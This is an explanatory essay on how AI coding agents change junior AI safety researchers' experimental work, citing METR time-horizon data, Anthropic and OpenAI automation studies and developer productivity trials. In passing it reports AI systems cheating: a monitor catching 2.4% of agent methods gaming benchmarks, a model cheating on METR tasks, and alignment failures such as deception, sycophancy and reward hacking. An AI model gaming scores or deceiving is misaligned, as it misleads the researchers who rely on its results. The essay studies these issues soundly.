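# AI coding agents and the value of junior researchers' execution work in AI safety

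## What is junior execution work in safety research, and how did coding tools change from 2024 to 2026?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Its best-known branch, alignment research, studies how to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. In much of this work, researchers train or prompt a language model (a text-producing system like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) under controlled conditions, measure what it does, and use the results to draw conclusions about the systems they worry about. These experiments take a lot of code, and much of the field has relied on its most junior people to write it. A junior researcher is someone in roughly their first two years of research who works on a direction set by someone else. Senior researchers set directions and supervise.

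Since 2024, AI coding tools have taken over a growing share of junior researchers' work. The newest tools, coding agents, take a written task description, then edit files, run commands and correct their own mistakes over many steps. If a senior researcher can hand a well-described experiment to an agent, the field may have less need for the junior researcher who used to run it. But the agent might also let that junior researcher run experiments that once needed a team. Safety organisations and training programmes have to decide whom to take on without knowing which effect is larger. Few studies sample junior safety researchers, so most of the evidence comes from similar groups, such as AI company staff and professional programmers.

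### A small project from start to finish

Suppose a senior researcher wonders whether training a model on one bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researcher has to turn this worry into a question that an experiment can answer, such as whether a model fine-tuned on dangerous medical advice (that is, trained further on a small, specialised set of examples) also lies more often about things unrelated to medicine. Choosing that question from the many possible ones is the senior researcher's job, and it takes research taste, the judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to believe.

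The junior researcher traditionally took over at this point. They built a dataset of perhaps several thousand medical questions with bad answers, and a matching set with good answers to test whether the bad content or fine-tuning itself changed the model. Typically, another language model wrote both sets, and the junior researcher read a sample and removed duplicates and "bad" answers that were actually harmless. They then wrote one program to do the fine-tuning and another to ask each finished model unrelated questions and score the answers, often by having a further model grade them.

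Next the junior launches the runs on rented processors. There might be thirty, covering three models, two datasets and five random seeds (different random starting points, which show how much of a result is luck). Some crash. One gets a suspiciously perfect score because the evaluation program loaded the wrong model, and finding that out can take a day or two. When the runs are clean, the junior reads the raw outputs, perhaps notices that the grader has been counting polite refusals as lies, fixes that, and plots each model's rate of dishonest answers.

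Junior and senior researchers interpret the results together, debating questions such as whether the gap between the two datasets is larger than the spread between seeds, and whether the model could simply have learned to sound careless. The senior researcher usually decides which follow-up to run and what the team can safely claim. In the write-up, the junior researcher drafts the methods and figures, and the senior researcher shapes the argument.

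Execution work is the long middle stage of a research project, in which someone turns an already specified idea into working code, completed runs, cleaned data and plots. Debugging and reading outputs are part of this work, but they also involve verification, which means checking that the code does what the researcher intended and that the result supports the claim. Catching an error such as miscounted refusals helped a project more than writing the plotting script, but on most projects the same junior researcher did both.

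### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The best record of how much the field valued this work before agents arrived is a May 2024 report on the talent needs of technical safety teams. It was published by MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that trains safety researchers, and draws on 31 anonymous interviews that MATS staff held in the winter and spring of 2024. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from around New Year 2026, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd described the interviewees as lab leads and hiring managers. They also included funders, strategists and policy experts, but not juniors as such, so the report is evidence about what employers wanted.

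MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors create new research agendas by linking theoretical arguments about AI risk to feasible experiments; MATS's examples included Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Iterators advance an existing agenda by running quick experiments and using each result to choose the next; examples included Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda. Amplifiers have enough technical background to follow the research but contribute most by managing people and projects.

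Nearly everyone wanted Iterators. The safety teams at the large AI companies had a long backlog of experiments to run, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. A small organisation had usually formed around one Connector's vision, so it had enough ideas but too few people to work on them. Only organisations of roughly 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first, because coordination had become their bottleneck. One of the report's contributors said afterwards that interviewees would ask for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

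Iterators can be experienced or junior. The large companies were most interested in experienced Iterators, who could design and run a series of experiments without step-by-step supervision. MATS judged that inexperienced Iterators could still contribute to teams with heavy empirical workloads, and that they would develop research taste by running many experiments and following the field's debates. On this view, execution work was also how junior researchers trained. MATS put a lot of weight on speed, and considered the faster of two candidates with the same score on a timed coding test to be the stronger Iterator.

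There are reasons to discount the ranking. A reader objected at the time that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, said in April 2024 that managers were its most important hire. Neither point affects the backlog, the part of the report most relevant to juniors. MATS updated the report in 2026.

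### What a fellowship is

Most juniors first do this work on a fellowship, a funded, months-long programme of research under a senior researcher, called a mentor. MATS is the largest. Its research phase lasted ten weeks in 2024, and the programme had 446 alumni by the time of the Cognitive Revolution interview. According to Kidd, the median fellow is 27, about a fifth of fellows don't yet have a bachelor's degree, and about 15% have a PhD. "Junior" therefore refers to research experience more than age.

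Fellowships became the usual way into AI safety because universities did not teach the subject and employers want proof of ability. A fellow leaves with a reference from a mentor whom other researchers know, evidence of having passed a demanding selection, and often a paper. Kidd thinks this proof matters more than the number of open jobs. He says safety teams have money and vacancies but struggle to find people above their bar. The bar is high because managers are stretched, so a newcomer has to be worth the time spent supervising them. At OpenAI some people manage 10 to 20 others, and one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had as many as 18. Kidd runs a fellowship programme, which is a reason for some caution about his view, but he also talks to the people doing the hiring.

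### From suggested lines to several agents at once

The tools came in four rough generations, and each moved the point at which a person has to step in.

Code completion came first with GitHub Copilot, which was released as a preview in June 2021 and went on general sale a year later. It suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. Chat followed with ChatGPT in November 2022. A researcher could describe a function or paste in an error message and get back code, which they still had to copy into the project, run and fix. Both kinds of tool are coding assistants, which help a person who is writing the program. Most coding help available to a fellow in early 2024 came from these assistants.

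A coding agent reads the existing files, makes a change, runs the program, reads any error and tries again until the program works or the agent stops without a fix. The start-up Cognition showed Devin in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agent a few months later. In the medical-advice project, a junior who would have asked an assistant for a plotting function can ask an agent for the whole evaluation program and come back to a finished draft.

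By 2026 researchers at the AI companies were running several agents in parallel. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least 4 running at once by mid-October, and more than a tenth had at least 16, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, which a typical fellow's stipend would not cover.

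### How fast the agents improved

The usual measure of this progress is the time horizon devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and averages their successful times. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

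The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth then sped up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released alongside the Claude Code preview in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought her forecasts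 were much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

By then, the most capable models were approaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The 95% interval around Opus 4.6's 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had few very long tasks, and only five of its 31 long tasks had measured human times, so METR used estimates for the rest. Small choices in the analysis also started to matter. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how one counts the runs in which the model cheated.

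METR responded on November 20, 2026, with an update to its time horizon measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that on the new version OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Newsroom America and Faisal both add that the models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement.

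A working week on METR's benchmark may not translate into a working week of a ten-week fellowship, because METR's tasks are clean, self-contained and automatically scored, and METR warns that agents do worse on messier ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about real tasks inside the two companies. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the benchmark trend would imply lengths 33 and 41 times greater. OpenAI also reported that its agents completed only 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

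Execution work probably falls between the two. METR says its times best describe a person with little prior context, such as a new hire, and a fellow in the first weeks of a project fits that description (though METR's professionals average about five years of experience). A well-specified experiment in a small, new codebase closely resembles a METR task, while one that has to run inside a company's training system is more like Naam's.

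### Displacement and enlargement

There are two hypotheses about how coding agents affect junior researchers. The displacement hypothesis is that teams take on fewer juniors because agents do the work that justified their places. For example, a senior researcher who used to write a page of instructions for a fellow gives the same page to an agent and has the plots by evening. The enlargement hypothesis is that juniors keep their places and take on larger projects. A fellow might do three hundred runs instead of thirty, or get to follow-up questions that used to wait for the next cohort.

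Kidd expected agents to lower the minimum technical skill a contributor needs, and guessed that Amplifiers would become the most sought-after type within a year or two. But he also said that Iterators were still the people everyone most wanted to hire, and that young applicants had an edge because they had grown up with the newest tools.

The two hypotheses can both be true because one concerns how many juniors a team needs and the other how much each of them does. For example, a senior might have three juniors who each complete four experiments a month until agents triple their rate to twelve. If the senior has time to steer and check only twenty experiments a month, two juniors are enough, each running ten instead of four. If the senior has time for forty, there is work for all three and a fourth. The managers with 18 people reporting to them make the first case plausible, and the backlogs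 that MATS heard about in 2024 make the second plausible.

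## Which parts of a safety project can agents now do without a junior?

The number of juniors a senior researcher needs depends on how much of a project an agent can finish from a page of instructions. In the summer of 2026, two groups tested this by giving whole research problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and got nearly opposite results. In one test, the agents' work beat proposals from experienced safety researchers. In the other, the scientists who had supplied the research questions rejected both papers the agents wrote.

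### Ten failures with a score attached

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the more successful test, in which teams of Claude agents had to train each of ten well-known failures out of a small open model. The failures included deception (lying under pressure), sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) and reward hacking (exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The other five were power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations and hiding uncertainty. Chen did the work on a fellowship run by Anthropic, which also makes Claude.

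Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with automatic scoring. A training method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model answers honestly 40% of the time and training raises that to 70%, the method has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't score well by improving on only one test.

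Four agents surveyed the literature on a failure, then five worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, picked a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, got a score back and tried again. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Methods that damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions scored zero.

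For all ten failures, the agents found a method that also improved results on another benchmark they had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues also had a weaker Claude model work on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the weaker model closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

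For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. Most of these people were past the junior stage. They averaged 2.5 years in technical safety research, and each had already written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a training method, which the team then implemented and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities. Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference across 30 pairs of runs.

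Anthropic rightly does not call this a direct comparison. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of the winner's lead is also luck, because the highest of 150 noisy scores will usually be a little too high. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

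The first version, on Anthropic's blog, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title narrows the claim by dropping "reliably" and adding "well-characterized". The addition makes the title more accurate, because people had worked out how to measure these failures before any agent started.

An earlier Anthropic experiment also gave agents a single number to raise. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Nine agents recovered 97% of the possible gain, and two people working for a week recovered 23%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

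### Two research questions without one

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when there is no such number. The Princeton-led group took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the two papers could grade the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for the conference.

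One question was whether researchers can break a model's "persona", its stable habits of behaviour, into separate traits and adjust each one by changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). It came from a safety project with authors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. The other question was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become unreliable on new data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and full web access.

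The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. Of the 11 colleagues who made predictions, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The research went badly. On a six-point scale, the persona paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their best ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped those ideas when the tests failed, and moved on to narrower claims. The automated reviewer available to the agents never accepted a draft, and they responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both finished with more than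 half of their model budget unspent. David Africa, one of the safety researchers who graded the persona paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". A repeat of the detector test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. For juniors, the most important gap is that no person attempted the same questions in the same six days, so we can't tell whether a fellow would have done better. The test also removed the mentor along with the junior. A mentor who saw the persona agent's plan on the second day would probably have told it that the dataset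 was too small, as mentors often tell fellows.

### Why the score matters so much

Both tests used Opus 4.8, so most of the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. An agent with a score to raise can succeed even if nearly all its attempts fail. For example, if each attempt independently has a 2% chance of beating the best human idea, 150 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and nobody has to look at the failures. Without a score, someone has to read and judge every result, which would take 75 hours for 150 results at half an hour each.

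The score also has to be a good measure of what the researchers want to improve. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so they used several benchmarks at once, kept one hidden, and checked general ability separately. Even then, the monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of the methods.

So a scoreable project still needs human judgement, but mostly at the start, when someone has to decide what counts as deception, find tests that measure it and make sure the tests work. In the medical-advice project, the grader was counting polite refusals as lies. Agents could search efficiently for a training method that lowers the rate of "dishonest" answers, but if no one had noticed the grader's mistake, they would have trained the model to stop refusing politely.

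Many questions in alignment have no trustworthy score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks fuzzy and argues that many are hard to supervise because people's judgement of the work is unreliable. The paper warns that automated research could look convincing but contain a serious error that neither people nor agents spot, leaving a company wrongly confident that its next model is safe, even if the agents are trying to help. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to start with failures that benchmarks can measure. Their examples of harder problems are supervising systems that are difficult for people to check and finding out what a model knows but doesn't report.

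### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured about themselves

Everyday research at an AI company mixes both kinds of problem, and two companies have published figures on how much of it agents now do. Anthropic's index, released in September 2026, uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main levels:

- AL0: no AI involvement.
- AL3: AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
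- AL4: AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works with no person involved.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese press account. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes.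 Outsiders can't do much to check the index. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on this subject as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary company releases.

The index covers all of Anthropic's AI development, of which safety is a small part. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion that went to AI-driven work. Safety researchers at Anthropic may therefore hand work to agents at least as readily as their colleagues do, though Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety effort.

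On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher up to several days. According to the same post, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Tasks of several days presumably need more intervention.

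OpenAI also took these measurements itself, using an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' agent sessions had succeeded. It excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, which probably involved less clearly defined tasks. The "researchers" also include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An intern who works only on well-defined tasks and needs correcting on half of them would still be useful to many safety teams, but the successful sessions needed someone who could tell when to step in.

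### Sorting the steps of a project

Epoch AI has also divided AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the experiment, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by these phases and found that most of it was code in January. By August, technical help and run monitoring had grown a lot, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

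Agents are also good at reproducing published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later. Together, the evidence suggests roughly the following division for a project like the medical-advice one.

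| Step | What agents can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Survey earlier work | Reliable as a first draft | Kirgis and colleagues: the graders praised the surveys, though the persona paper cited 16 works and the original 52 |
| Rerun a published experiment | Reliable when the code and data are available | Anthropic, on CORE-Bench |
| Write and debug programs, launch runs | Reliable in a small, new codebase | Kirgis and colleagues |
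| Find a method that raises a fixed score | Reliable, and often better than one-off human ideas | Chen and colleagues |
| Do a day's work inside a company's own systems | Usually needs a person to step in | OpenAI |
| Choose or build the dataset | Needs close direction | Kirgis and colleagues: small, hand-picked or artificial data |
| Write the paper | Needs close direction | Kirgis and colleagues: dense prose, and both papers over the page limit |
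| Decide whether a result supports the claim | Often fails | Kirgis and colleagues: a few failed tests became a claim that no method could work |
| Abandon an approach and start again | Fails | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Choose the question and how to score it | People still do this | Chen and colleagues, OpenAI |

The steps that agents can do reliably used to take up most of a junior's time on the medical-advice project. The remaining execution work is smaller and harder to specify. It is mainly building a dataset that can answer the research question and reading outputs closely enough to notice when something is wrong.

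The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They were right about engineering, but ideas have been less of an obstacle than they thought, at least at the beginning of a project. The graders in the Princeton test found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong after those hypotheses failed, when they had to work out whether the idea was bad or the test was too weak. That takes research taste, which a junior is still developing too.

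### Low apples and high apples

The economist Tom Cunningham models research as apple picking, where agents take the easiest gains first and people work on what is left.

If a field had a hundred possible improvements and agents could make sixty of them, those sixty might arrive within weeks, and progress would look spectacular. The other forty would then arrive at the pace of human work, and each would be harder than the average of the original hundred. Anyone who extrapolated from the first few weeks would badly overestimate later progress, unless a better model extended the agents' reach. Juniors would suffer most, because they used to start on the easier improvements that agents would now make.

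The safety research in the study of ten failures mostly looks like this. The agents stuck to methods that were already popular. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is a published technique, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of methods. The range of ideas narrowed slightly while the scores kept rising. But the agents may have been capable of more original work. When Chen and colleagues made two extra agents submit only ideas that a judge model rated as novel, the scores were as good or better, though a broader audit of the models' behaviour gave mixed results.

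The model fits less well in two ways. The first is that people can bring more problems within agents' reach. Agents can't tackle a failure that nobody can measure, but a good benchmark makes it measurable. New benchmarks will keep being needed, because some failures are too new or rare to have one, and existing tests get too easy as models improve. Building and checking benchmarks takes many hours of careful reading, and juniors can do much of it under supervision.

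Agents are also useful on the harder questions. In the Princeton test, they did all the engineering for questions they could not answer. A researcher with better judgement could have used that engineering to run better experiments. People working on what agents can't do alone would therefore have far more help than the low-hanging-fruit model suggests. This supports the enlargement hypothesis, provided the junior has enough judgement, or enough access to a mentor's, to direct the agents.

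In a July 2026 report on the economics of AI that improves itself, Cunningham and several co-authors make a related distinction between speed-ups in "narrow" and "broad" capabilities. They call for more data on where AI systems are weak compared with human researchers.

### Is alignment short of experiments or of concepts?

All of this matters less if execution was never the bottleneck in alignment. Some researchers think the field mainly lacks concepts. We can measure whether a small model contradicts itself under pressure, but no one has a good account of what it would mean for a much more capable system to have a hidden goal, or what evidence would show that it didn't. More runs won't settle that. On this view, agents speed up work that was not scarce, and the field should look for Connectors, whether or not they can code.

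Wen and colleagues say the opposite, that alignment is bottlenecked by people because there are far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. The employers MATS interviewed in 2024 also described long backlogs. But these people already have an experimental agenda, so it isn't surprising that they need more researchers. Their backlogs show that there is plenty to do, but not that doing it would solve the hardest problems.

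A better reply is that other sciences are limited by concepts too, and experiments often lead to new ones. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900 to explain precise measurements of heat radiation. Researchers similarly discovered emergent misalignment when a model they had trained on insecure code for another purpose gave strange answers to unrelated questions. If concepts come from surprises like that, making experiments easier to run should produce more new concepts.

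This reply defeats the claim that execution is beside the point, but it doesn't show that execution is enough to correct a wrong concept. A physicist with a wrong theory usually runs into a measurement that contradicts it. In alignment, the most worrying cases involve future systems that nobody can experiment on yet, or systems that might behave well because they are under test, so a wrong concept can survive for longer. Someone also has to recognise a surprising result when it appears. The persona agent did produce one result that Kirgis and colleagues describe as potentially interesting, in a paper that the human experts rejected. It found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make the model misbehave more broadly.

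## How much faster do people work with agents, and does the speed produce more research?

Even an agent that can do all the engineering on a project may save a researcher less time than it seems, because someone has to describe the task, wait for the agent, read its output and fix its mistakes. The hours saved may also go into work that adds little. Speed uplift is how much faster people do given tasks with AI than without it, and value uplift is how much more valuable their total output becomes. Agents could triple a fellow's speed but barely raise the value of their output.

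METR, the non-profit that developed the time horizon metric, has run most of the studies that directly measure how much faster people work with agents. None of them samples junior safety researchers. The closest group is METR's own technical staff, who work on AI safety but are not juniors.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR's first experiment is mostly out of date, but it shaped the later ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. All of them regularly contribute to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined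 whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

Counting lines of code or submitted changes can show a gain where there is none, because AI may write longer code and people can split one job into several changes. METR avoided this by having the programmers define each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it, and then measuring only how long the task took.

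In a METR study, programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

The slowdown itself is weak evidence about how agents would affect a fellow in 2026. Most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor, which fewer than half of them had tried before. They also had an average of five years' experience on their project, which typically had over a million lines of code and strict standards, so they had a great deal of knowledge that the model lacked. A fellow starting on a small, new codebase doesn't have that advantage over the model.

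On average, the programmers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. This misjudgement matters more today because much of the later evidence consists of people estimating their own gains. One of them, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, described how it can happen. While a prompt was running, the programmer would look at social media and stay there long after it had finished, though they did this much less during the study. They also lost time repeatedly fixing the same small breaches of coding style.

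### Why the follow-up trial broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when coding agents were spreading. Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of them small and new. They supplied over 800 tasks from 143 codebases. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results did not reliably show how much AI was helping.

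The raw results suggest a speedup, but both are also consistent with no effect. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The bigger problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

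This can badly distort the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without it and two hours each with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the programmer 2.8 times as fast. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial measures no speed-up.

Other problems also affected the results. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

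METR thinks the programmers were probably faster with AI than in early 2025, and that its estimates are likely a lower bound. It adds that selection seemed to affect a minority of people and tasks, which limits the error. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, put the speed-up at 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted saving at least an hour, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. It reached 20% by assuming that half the sample was missing and that the missing half resembled the top of the observed range. Because this correction only extrapolates from gains the trial recorded, it can't account for missing tasks that AI made ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which needed data on task times, did not use the larger trial for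 these reasons.

### Transcripts from seven METR staff

If people won't work without AI, researchers can instead estimate how long their AI-assisted work would have taken by hand. A METR researcher tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven members of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026.

For each person and day, a language model read the summarised transcripts and estimated how many hours an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. Its instructions excluded failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up the agent. The researcher estimated the time each person actually spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which that person typed at least one message. Dividing the first estimate by the second gave METR a time saving of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

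METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the seven people were. The language model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR had for comparison, and most of its errors were overestimates. The model's estimates were also for a generic engineer, but staff specialise and would have done their own tasks faster. Several of the seven estimated their own savings for a few days, and every estimate was lower than the calculated one.

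The person with the 13x figure averaged more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Much of the time saved may therefore come from running agents in parallel, which METR's trials would have missed because people did one task at a time. It's hard to be sure with only seven people, and the extra work done in parallel may have been the least important.

### From a faster task to a faster week

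Even an accurate 4x on coding would not make a researcher four times as fast, because only part of the job is coding. Suppose a share p of someone's old working time goes on tasks that AI makes k times faster. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the faster part shrinks to p/k. The person can therefore do the same work faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding and agents make that coding four times as fast, the 20 hours of coding shrink to five. The week's work then takes 25 hours, so the researcher works 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours of work would remain, so the researcher could work at most twice as fast.

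| Share of old time that AI speeds up | Those tasks 4x faster | Those tasks 10x faster | Those tasks instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 50% | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2x |
| 80% | 2.5x | 3.6x | 5x |

METR's own example seems to contradict this. A researcher spends four hours a day coding with Claude Code at 4x speed and four hours in meetings at 1x. Coding again takes up half the day and is sped up 4x, but METR gives the total speed-up as 2.5x instead of 1.6x.

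The difference comes from when the time was measured. In METR's example, the researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding with the agent. Those four hours produce what would have taken 16 without it, so the day contains 20 hours of work at the old pace, a 2.5x speedup. Coding makes up 80% of those 20 hours, and putting 80% into the formula above also gives 2.5x. Someone who spent half their time coding before agents, and took on nothing new, would now spend only a fifth of it coding (five hours out of 25, for what used to be a 40-hour week).

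When someone reports being four times faster at coding and spending half their time on it, we need to know whether they mean half their time before agents or half their time now. If they mean now, they have probably taken on a good deal of extra coding, and the 2.5x figure counts that extra work at full value.

Execution work used to take a large share of a fellow's time on the medical-advice project. If that share was 80% and agents made all of the work four times faster, the project would take 40% as long. Assuming a fourfold speedup throughout is generous, because agents help less with building the dataset and reading outputs. The formula also counts only the hours that a person works, and training runs on rented processors take as long as they did before.

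### Extra work that was only worth doing because it was cheap

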